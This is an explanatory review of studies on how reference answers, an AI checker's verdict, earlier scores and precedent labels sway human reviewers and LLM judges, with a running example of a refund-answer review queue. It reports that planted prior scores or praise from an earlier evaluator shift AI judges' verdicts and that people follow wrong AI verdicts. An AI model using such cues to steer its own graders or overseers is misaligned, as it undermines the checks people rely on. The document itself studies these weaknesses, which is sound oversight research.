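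Twenty native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, each rated the same 100 machine translations of sentences from Chinese news on a scale from 1 (none of the meaning) to 5 (all of it). Each sentence also had four professional human translations. The raters worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different human translation. Another five people, who knew Chinese, rated the same machine translations against the original text.

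One machine translation read, "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it 3.4 on average when the human version they saw was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Across all 100 sentences, the four groups' averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

Fomicheva and Specia measured bias mainly through agreement. If the reference influences raters, two people who see the same one should agree more than two people who see different ones. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.197 for raters with the same reference and 0.163 for raters with different references. Fomicheva and Specia considered the difference statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biased the raters. They had deliberately chosen sentences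 in which the machine translation resembled some human translations much more than others, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary text.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same ratings in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They found that Fomicheva and Specia had made several calculation mistakes that left their margins of error too narrow. With the standard method, the margins for the two kappa values overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance.

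Ma and colleagues also dismissed the differences between the groups' averages, which spanned 0.76 points, because individual raters who saw the same reference differed by as much as 0.97. This comparison is a little unfair, because strict and lenient raters partly cancel out in the average of a group of five. The strictest and most lenient raters within each group were between 0.55 and 0.97 points apart. With individual differences of that size, the averages of four such groups would typically span about 0.3 points by chance, less than half the actual span. Some of the span probably comes from the references, unless the groups happened to differ in some other way.

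Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment to look for unfair scores rather than disagreement. Professional translators corrected each machine translation, seeing only it and the original text. In separate runs, online workers scored the uncorrected machine translation against an ordinary human translation and against the corrected version. The corrected version changes only what the translator thought needed fixing, so a good machine translation should not lose points against it for its choice of words. If ordinary human translations bias raters, some machine translations should score high against the corrected version and low against the ordinary one.

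The human reference clearly misled the raters on only 2 of the 170 translations, one in each language. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for the 70 translations from English to Spanish. In the Chinese case, a mistake in the human translation lowered the score of a good machine translation. In the Spanish case, the machine had translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man) and the human translator had written "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man), both of which are acceptable.

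The two papers' results are closer than their opposite conclusions suggest. A correlation shows whether raters put the translations in the same order. If one reference made raters half a point stricter with every translation, the average score would fall, as it seems to have done in some of Fomicheva and Specia's groups, but the correlation would not change. Removing the label in the Tamil and Hindi tests also changed the level of the scores but not the order of the systems. A reference that does little harm to a ranking could therefore still move an output above or below an approval threshold.

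### Judging against the source

Fomicheva and Specia recommended comparing machine translations with the source text unless only a few correct translations are possible. The source can't favour one good wording over another in the target language. But raters must then know both languages well, and such people are harder to find and cost more. Ma and colleagues add that rating against the source is slower and more difficult, and that raters who know the source language to different degrees may score inconsistently. In Fomicheva and Specia's experiment, the five bilingual raters agreed with one another about as much as raters who shared a reference did, with a kappa of 0.190. The experiment had no independent measure of who was right.

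The corrected translations in Ma and colleagues' experiment offer a compromise. One bilingual translator corrects the output, and people who know only the target language then judge how serious the corrections are. This requires fewer bilingual people than having every rater read the source, but a translator still has to correct every output.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that the source is necessary in principle, whatever it costs. A rater can judge fluency, meaning how natural a translation sounds, from the translation alone. Adequacy, meaning how well the translation preserves what the original says, is a relation between the two texts, so a rater needs both to judge it. They give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which does not make clear whose proposal it was. If the human translator decides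 that it was Mohan's, a rater who has the human translation but not the source will mark down a machine translation that keeps the ambiguity, although it is more faithful. If the machine makes the same unsupported choice as the human, the rater will see nothing wrong.

Raters who see both the source and a human reference may still rely mostly on the reference. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a program that scores a translation using both texts. Giving it an unrelated reference lowered its scores more than ten times as much as giving it an unrelated source. People may behave differently, but Ma and colleagues thought online workers would be unlikely to use the source if a reference was also on the screen, because they could finish the task without the source.

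### When the human version is no longer the best

Researchers running the translation experiments of 2016 and 2017 could reasonably assume that the human translation was better than the machine's. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined whether this still holds, using results from the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year. In some of these comparisons, annotators mark the errors in every translation, including the human reference, so they must judge the reference against the source.

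In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs for which the data included one. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three. The human translation from Japanese to Chinese came second of 15 entries, the one from English to Spanish came eighth of 15, and the two from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Three language pairs are a small sample, and a human translation from Chinese to English had already come twelfth of 16 in 2023. Annotators found at least one error in 87 per cent of that translation's segments, compared with 19 per cent for the English–Spanish one. Whether a reference is good enough to serve as the standard therefore depends on who made it as well as on how good machine translation has become.

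Kim and colleagues also deliberately put errors into references to test the effect on automatic scoring programs. Changed names of people or places were the hardest errors for the programs to detect, and they reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. The study did not test human raters, but a rater who has only the reference to compare against cannot tell that a name in it is wrong, and may well mark down a machine translation that has the right one.

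A reference helps most when it is clearly better than the outputs and the rater could not judge them well alone. An English speaker who knows no Chinese would have little basis for judging a translation from Chinese without a human one to compare it with, so even a flawed human translation is very useful. Human stories likewise helped online workers judge a model's stories, which were worse at the time. Once the outputs are as good as the reference, the differences between them no longer show which is better, and a rater who counts every difference as a fault will reject good work. If the outputs are better, that rater will penalise their improvements.

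The same thing can happen with the refund answers. Suppose the company accepts returns within 30 days, or 60 if the product is faulty, but the employee who wrote the model answer forgot about faulty products. If an AI answer correctly mentions both periods, a reviewer who compares it with the model answer may think the AI invented the 60 days and reject it. If another answer tells a customer with a broken kettle that the limit is 30 days, the reviewer approves it because it matches the model answer. A reviewer who had the customer's question and the returns policy, the equivalent of the source text, could judge both answers correctly, but would need to know the policy well or spend time reading it.

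The company could still use human answers by adding some to the queue without a label, as in the Tamil and Hindi tests. Reviewers would score them like any others, and the company would learn how its AI compares with its staff without telling reviewers which is supposed to be better. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the human answers, for example by their typing errors.

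## Checkers of AI answers with the AI's verdict hidden or delayed

A human translation or recording gives raters something to compare the machine's version with, but they still have to judge its quality themselves. Some review screens also show an AI system's verdict. The refund reviewer's screen does this indirectly, because the gain of +20 it shows is based on an automatic grader's score of 60. A firm could remove the verdict, show only the evidence behind it, or hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

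### One AI checker, shown in different ways

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, varied how much of an AI checker's work people could see while checking facts. They recruited raters on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The raters could search the web. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer for each sentence.

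The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined the checker's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, so it was always between 50 and 100 per cent.

Overall, the checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters working without help. A firm has little reason to ask people about sentences that the checker handles better, so Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters without help.

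Ten groups of about 72 raters took part, with each rater in only one group. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the checker's output. One of these saw only the search results, another saw the search results with the selected quotes, and the other six saw various combinations of the verdict, the confidence figure, and the quotes with the checker's reasoning. The tenth group saw two full outputs, one with an argument that the sentence was accurate and the other with an argument that it was not.

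| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

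(The 45 per cent is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row and the checker's own accuracy of 60.5 per cent.)

When the checker was wrong, raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict were right less than half the time, much less often than they would have been without any help. This happened even though the screen warned them that the fact-check could be misleading and their instructions told them to be critical of it. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes did not have this drop in accuracy, perhaps because the quotes were often still useful when the checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

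Removing the verdict hides little if the reasoning stays on the screen. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the reasoning includes the claim that several sources confirm that strawberries contain vitamin C, so few readers would need a label to guess the verdict. Raters who saw reasoning without a verdict were not clearly more accurate than raters who had no help.

### What hiding the verdict gained and lost

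Compared with raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict, those who saw only search results and quotes were right about 19 percentage points more often when the checker was wrong. When the checker was right, they were right about 7 points less often. Which of these matters more depends on how often the checker is right. If p is that share, hiding the reasoning and verdict improves accuracy when:

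79.3p + 64(1 − p) > 86p + 45(1 − p)

Hiding the checker's conclusions is better than showing them when p, the share of sentences it gets right, is below about 0.74. The checker was right on 60.5 per cent of the 280 hard sentences, so hiding its conclusions made sense there. Across all 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and showing its conclusions would have been better if raters had reacted in the same way to the full set. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat the quotes on sentences where the checker was more confident. The same pattern appears with prior scores.

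The evidence that hiding the verdict helps is weaker than the evidence that following a wrong verdict does harm. The 3.5-point difference between the quotes and the display with reasoning and verdict could be due to chance. Raters shown the quotes did better than raters without help (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with the group without help. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low nearly one time in five. The drop in accuracy when raters saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

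Hiding the confidence figure made little difference when raters could still see the reasoning and verdict. When the checker was right, raters were right 86 per cent of the time without the figure and 84 per cent with it. When the checker was wrong, both groups did significantly worse than raters without help.

The confidence figure seems to matter more when it is shown with only the verdict. Jain and colleagues report that raters who saw both relied too much on a wrong verdict, while those who saw only the verdict did not. But the evidence for this difference is weak. When the checker was wrong, showing the verdict and confidence together multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.70. Among the displays that the researchers did not consider clearly harmful, which included the verdict alone, the worst multiplied the odds by 0.71. The verdict may therefore cause most of the harm. The confidence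 figure was also never above 62 per cent on these sentences, which might have been expected to discourage raters from relying on the verdict.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of ratings right. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent on the sentences that the checker had got wrong. But raters with the same bonus who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without AI help.

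These results don't show how many false approvals each display caused. Following a wrong verdict can lead to a false approval or a wrongful rejection. Jain and colleagues reported both together as errors, so hiding the verdict may have reduced one much more than the other.

### Using the AI's confidence without showing it

Jain and colleagues got more use out of the checker's confidence figure than the raters did, by using it to decide which sentences needed human review. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and otherwise took a majority vote of human raters. With raters who had no AI help, this combination was right on 89.3 per cent of all sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the checker alone and 80.6 per cent for human majorities alone. The combination reached 91.3 per cent when the raters saw the search results and quotes.

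The firm with the refund answers could likewise run its automatic grader many times on each answer and send the answer to a reviewer only when the runs disagree, without showing the reviewer the scores. This works only if the grader's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain on new answers will probably be slightly smaller.

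Practice may also explain part of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent, because some of the raters who saw the quotes had done the task before. When Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, individuals without help were right on 74.1 per cent of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3 per cent. In that round, the combined system reached 90.3 per cent with unassisted raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who saw the quotes, so the quotes no longer gave a clear benefit.

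These practised raters' accuracy on the hard sentences fell from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent when they saw the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence together. A similar display without the confidence figure did not lower accuracy significantly. The weighting model predicts this drop when reviewers improve and the AI does not, so a screen that helps new staff may make experienced staff less accurate.

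This AI checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times. Showing the verdict may work better with a stronger checker, because it would be right more often. But if the firm sends people only the answers the checker is unsure about, its accuracy on those answers could stay low even as its overall accuracy rises.

### Risk scores for criminal defendants

Two older experiments show that a score can sway people without making them more accurate. Both used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will commit another crime. American courts have used such predictions when deciding on bail, sentences and parole.

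In one experiment, 225 online workers read short profiles of 40 people who had been arrested in Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles and was right 54.2 per cent of the time. A second group also saw the COMPAS scores and was right 51.0 per cent of the time. A third group saw the scores with a warning that they might classify too many minority offenders as high-risk, and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0 per cent of the time, so the workers would have done better by copying it.

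The other experiment suggests that the scores did influence the workers. It used the same 40 defendants but altered their scores. One group saw scores 3 points below the real ones and another saw scores 3 points above them, within the limits of a scale from 0 to 10. The workers' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the group shown low scores and 5.96 in the group shown high ones. The displayed scores differed by at most 6 points and the workers' scores differed by 2.08, so on average the workers gave the displayed score a weight of at least about 0.35.

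Since COMPAS was the better predictor, giving its real scores that much weight should have improved the workers' predictions. One reason it did not may be that people and COMPAS tend to make similar predictions, as earlier research had found, which leaves less to gain from combining them. A yes-or-no prediction can also stay the same when a risk rating moves by a point or two. An experiment had to measure both influence and accuracy to find that the score strongly influenced the workers but had no effect on their accuracy.

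### Deciding before the verdict appears

In delayed reveal, people record their own judgement before they see the score. Neither COMPAS experiment used this procedure, which gives a firm an independent score and lets it see how much the AI's verdict changed each reviewer's judgement. The same choice of order arises when peer reviewers revise their scores after new information or when forensic examiners see a computer's match score.

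Much of the research on this procedure predates the release of ChatGPT. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to help identify findings in X-rays. It compared showing the AI's findings from the start with showing them after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. The radiologists who decided first considered the AI's advice less useful. They may have been showing healthy independence or reluctance to reconsider, and it is impossible to tell which from ratings of usefulness. The result may not apply to customer service, because the study had few participants and all of them were specialists.

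Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept the AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI. This may not improve verdicts, however, because people who resist wrong advice may also resist good advice.

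Delayed reveal also takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people who had marked student work to check an AI's marks. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which is roughly what delayed reveal requires. All four workshop groups called this inefficient, and some participants felt frustrated or useless.

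The graders preferred to concentrate on the answers where a check mattered most, such as those the AI had given no points or full points, or those where a low mark would make a student fail. Graders can't pick out these answers if the AI's marks are hidden, but software could do it for them without revealing the marks, just as Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to select sentences. Delayed reveal could then be practical for a firm, because it would apply only to the few answers that most need it.

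### Whether people defend their first answer

People who have committed to an answer may defend it, even against good advice. If so, delaying the AI's verdict would only replace it as an anchor with the reviewer's own first score. The refund reviewer who has recorded a score of 80 might then dismiss a grader's correct warning that the refund period is wrong.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which everyone who saw an AI's answer first gave their own estimate. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could revise. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers put them to it directly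 beforehand.

People revised their first answers, and their accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent afterwards, although copying the model's original answers would have given them 75 per cent. They also moved towards the model when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. The average shift would take a person who began with 50 per cent confidence in the model's answer to about 82 per cent if the answer was right, or about 69 per cent if it was wrong. The shift towards wrong answers was smaller partly because the model sometimes changed its answer during the conversation.

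Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of cases where the model was wrong. Opposing arguments did not help the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment either, but those raters couldn't question the AI and had much more text to read than any other group.

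Participants in the second study had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on the same subjects, for at least $840 each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

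The list did not help. People were right 73 per cent of the time with it and 74 per cent of the time without it. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

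So the participants gave up their own answers too easily, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. But this is only a weak test of the objection, because most of them knew little about the subjects. In the first study, their initial guesses were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to defend them. A refund specialist who has just read the returns policy may be more stubborn. The studies also had no group that saw the AI's answer without giving an estimate first, so they can't show whether committing to an answer weakened the AI's influence or had no effect.

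The researchers separately recruited ten people to answer the 48 questions with web searches but without AI. They averaged 73 per cent correct, almost the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of the weakest people and lowered those of the strongest, leaving nearly everyone close to the model's own 75 per cent. This is only a suggestion, because the group was small and recruited separately.

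In the second study, participants committed to an answer before doing any research, then did the research after seeing GPT-4's answer. A firm designing a review tool could instead delay the reveal until the end. The refund reviewer would look up the returns policy, check the answer against it and record a score before seeing the grader's verdict. If the firm asked only for a quick first impression before the reveal, the verdict would still influence the reviewer's checking.

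### What a rejection costs, and who does the checking

Even when the AI's suggestion stays on the screen, other features of the task affect how many errors people let through. *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on correcting AI-suggested labels, gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to say whether a figure was right or wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one.

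The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones (false approvals) but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for who the workers were and how long they spent. A firm that measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in false approvals.

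The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group rejects. The same could work for refund answers. If reviewers have to rewrite every answer they reject, approving is easier, even when the grader's score is hidden.

The experiment also compared workers by their attitudes to AI. Of the 2,784 workers, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week before, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more sceptical workers caught more of the planted errors than those who thought well of AI and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers describe attitude as a stronger predictor of performance than demographic characteristics, though some of those mattered too. Workers aged 35 or over, for example, missed fewer errors than younger ones.

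The sceptics' higher accuracy may partly reflect the mix of figures. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. On that mix, a reviewer who rejects more readily will tend to score better, even if they are no better at telling right figures from wrong ones. In a queue where most answers are good, rejecting more readily could lower accuracy. A firm that mainly wants to avoid false approvals might still prefer sceptical reviewers.

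The workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. They may be closer to the people a firm would get if it hired online workers without asking about their attitudes, so assuming that ordinary reviewers are sceptical enough would be risky.

All the workers in this experiment saw the supposed AI figures, so it can't show whether hiding them would have reduced errors. Hiding them would be simple in a task like this, because workers could type in the value from the table and software could compare it with the AI's figure. Anyone who misread the table would then cause a disagreement that someone else could check, instead of approving the AI's mistake.

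Even then, reviewers would miss some errors. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent when recognising the error required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Similarly, hiding the grader's verdict will not help a refund reviewer who doesn't know the returns policy.

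## AI judges given the earlier score of a revised answer

Researchers have tested how an earlier score affects verdicts on revised AI answers, but only with language models as reviewers, and people may react differently. The experiment is still the closest match to the refund reviewer's screen, because it varied the prior score of a supposedly revised answer while keeping the answer itself the same. The results also matter directly to firms that now use language models, known as AI judges, to decide which answers go out.

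### A random low score on an unchanged answer

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer for each of 20 tasks. The tasks covered summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4.0 or more counted as acceptance.

In the first condition, the judge received only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In the second, the researchers also told it that the answer was a revision. In the third, they added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which they had picked at random from below 4.0 but presented as genuine. They ran every combination many times and collected 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

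| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.19 |

The change in the last model's mean score and the last two changes in acceptance could be due to chance. Acceptance depends on how many scores are close to 4.0, which is why Qwen accepted far fewer answers even though its mean score fell slightly less than DeepSeek's.

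The number of valid scores makes these results look more precise than they are, because the scores all come from the same 20 answers. With a different mix of similar tasks, Claude's drop could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.25 and 1.14 points. Scores for code reviews barely moved, while those for the other three types of task fell by about 0.3 points on average.

The judges could not have known that the prior score was random and deserved no weight. A firm would still end up with rejections unrelated to the answer. Some of those rejections may have been correct by luck, since nobody had established what each answer deserved. The experiment could reveal wrongful rejections but not whether a high prior score leads to false approvals, because every prior score was below the threshold. Newer models have also surpassed all eight judges.

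### A blend on one task, a flat deduction on another

For one of the summaries, GPT-4.1 behaved much like the weighting model. The researchers tried prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, which average 2.475. Each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27, as a weight of 0.27 would. Without any history, it gave the summary 4.245, so the model predicts:

0.733 × 4.245 + 0.267 × 2.475 = 3.77

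The actual average was 3.82. The attempt number was always 2 in this test, so the rise must have come from the prior score.

The pattern was different for a creative-writing answer, which GPT-4.1 scored 5.00 without any history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history. The first digit of the score changed from 5 to 4 almost every time, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If GPT-4.1 had blended the prior score with its own judgment, the new score would have been lower after 1.0 than after 3.9. It seems instead to have deducted about the same amount for any history of failure, whether the earlier score was a near miss or terrible. Kapetanovic and colleagues can't tell whether the prior score or the attempt number caused this deduction, because they added both at once.

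Seeing an earlier draft without a score may affect AI judges less than seeing an earlier score. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six older models score improved answers with and without their revision history. Showing the history raised the average score for four models and lowered it for two. The largest change was a drop from 5.23 to 4.94. These shifts had no consistent direction, unlike those in the Infobip experiment, where every prior score was failing.

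### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues' second experiment could measure accuracy because people had already labelled the items, which were 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Each message was compliant, drifting (presumably from the campaign's stated purpose) or prohibited. An older AI classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly, and GPT-4.1 then judged them all.

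For the 222 errors, the history contained the classifier's own wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 per cent of them without the history and 11.26 per cent with it. The revision note alone did not lower the rate, which was 22.97 per cent.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these messages correctly without the history and 150 with it. On 17 of the 167 (10.18 per cent), it switched to the wrong label that the researchers had supplied. GPT-4.1 could not have worked out which wrong label to choose from an attempt number, so the earlier verdict itself probably caused these switches.

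Some of those 17 switches may have been false approvals. All 219 messages were drifting or prohibited, so any switch to "compliant" would have been wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't report how many of the switches were to "compliant".

The experiment also measures only the harm of seeing earlier labels, because every label in the history was wrong. In real use, the classifier labeled about half the messages correctly (219 of 441), and GPT-4.1 did no better without the history (215). The classifier's real labels therefore arguably deserved some weight, and showing them might have done little or no harm overall.

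### Warning the judge or removing the history

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies that left the history in the prompt. In one, they told the judge to work through each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they told it to use only the criteria and disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They ran each version with and without the history, so the results also show the effect of removing it.

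Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning removed the effect on the scoring task, which used GPT-4.1 and a single summary. Showing the judge the earlier score lowered the new score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the deduction no longer depended on the size of the earlier score.

The warning raised the average score with the history from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the threshold. But it also raised the average without the history, from 4.25 to 4.50. The warning seems to have raised GPT-4.1's scores overall without reducing the effect of the history.

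The warning worked better on the compliance messages. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | 222 earlier errors, history removed | 222 earlier errors, history shown | 219 earlier correct labels, history removed | 219 earlier correct labels, history shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step-by-step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
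| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 was right about 163 of the 219 messages whether or not it saw the wrong label. The estimated loss of accuracy therefore fell to zero, though the margin of error still allows a loss of about 5 percentage points. When shown the wrong label, GPT-4.1 switched to it on seven messages, but it changed enough other answers from wrong to right to make up for them. Even with the warning, it corrected 50 of the 222 earlier errors when it saw the history, compared with 66 when it didn't.

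Across both groups, GPT-4.1 labelled 175 messages correctly when given the history and the ordinary prompt. Adding the warning raised this to 213, removing the history instead raised it to 215, and doing both raised it to 229. The warning may help even without the history because it also tells the judge to stick to the criteria.

A warning can recover most of the benefit of removal, at least for one model on one kind of message, but it did nothing useful on the summary, so a firm would have to test it on each model and task. Removing an irrelevant score needs no such test, because the judge can't react to a number that isn't in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning is harder to recommend. It increased the number of corrections but made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the messages the classifier had labelled correctly, and the history lowered its accuracy in both groups.

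### Praise from an earlier judge

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which are built to return a choice or a score without written reasoning. The models rated 1,500 edited headlines for funniness, 1,500 chatbot replies for helpfulness and 1,500 news summaries for relevance. In one version of the prompt, the researchers claimed that an earlier automated evaluator had rated the text near the top of the scale, and in another, near the bottom.

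All three models gave higher scores after the favourable claim on every task. With scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the difference between the two versions ranged from 0.8 points for Clef Flash on summaries to 19.1 for Perplexity Decider on headlines. Jev's largest difference was 11.8 points, for chatbot replies. If the scores from the refund firm's automatic grader shifted as much as that, an answer that deserved 60 could pass or fail the threshold of 65 depending on what an earlier grader had said.

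Perplexity Decider's scores did not change when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated identical requests, yet it was the most affected by the earlier verdict on two of the three tasks, so repeating requests would not have exposed the problem.

The study does not show that a high prior score causes false approvals. The earlier verdict was a phrase rather than a number, the texts were not presented as revisions, and the models did not approve or reject anything. The differences above also combine the effects of praise and criticism, so they don't show how much praise alone raises a score.

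More influence did not always increase error, either. In a similar test, the prompt claimed that earlier readers had rated the text highly. Compared with a prompt that gave no reader verdict, this claim increased Perplexity Decider's average distance from human ratings by 4.8 points on headlines but reduced it by 1.1 points on summaries.

Agrawal and Mamidi also had the models choose between two texts, with a note on which one an earlier evaluator had selected. They instructed the models in this test to judge only the texts, but the note still changed the probability of choosing the selected text by up to 5 percentage points. They did not test the note without this instruction, which may have reduced the effect.

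### Past approvals of similar requests

Studies of refund and claims decisions offer stronger evidence that an earlier approval can lead to a new one, although the earlier approvals were for other customers' requests. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases that closely resembled it, then changed only the decisions recorded for those cases.

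In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed an advertised feature. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play but allowed exceptions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and granted it in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

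Across 65 requests under nine policies, switching the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7 points. In a separate set of fictional policies, the switch raised Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 30.9 points.

Recorded denials influenced DeepSeek more than recorded approvals. Compared with past cases that had no recorded decision, approvals raised its approval rate by about 11 to 14 points, while denials lowered it by about 28 to 31. If prior scores work the same way, low scores would cause more wrongful rejections than high scores would cause false approvals. The comparison is loose because the recorded decisions were about other customers' requests, while a prior score is about the same answer.

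Past cases still affected DeepSeek's decisions when the recorded decisions were hidden. It approved 33.1 per cent of requests shown beside cases that deserved approval and 59.2 per cent beside cases that deserved denial. Borderline requests may have looked weaker next to strong ones, much as reviews seemed less positive to people who had started with very positive ones. The drop in approvals was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not simply a correction.

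Even so, removing the recorded decisions limited the damage from errors in them. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, DeepSeek's decisions moved 18.3 points towards the errors. Removing all the recorded decisions reduced this to 2.9 points. When the errors were in the most similar cases, removal reduced the movement only from 40.2 to 16.7 points. Having a model decide each past case afresh reduced it further, to between 4.9 and 9.8 points.

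On the fictional policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of switching the recorded decisions, from 55.1 points to 37.5. But reasoning also made it stricter. When it saw no past cases, its approval rate fell from 54.4 to 25.0 per cent. The effect may therefore have shrunk partly because DeepSeek would have refused more of the requests anyway.

### Scores the judge has just given

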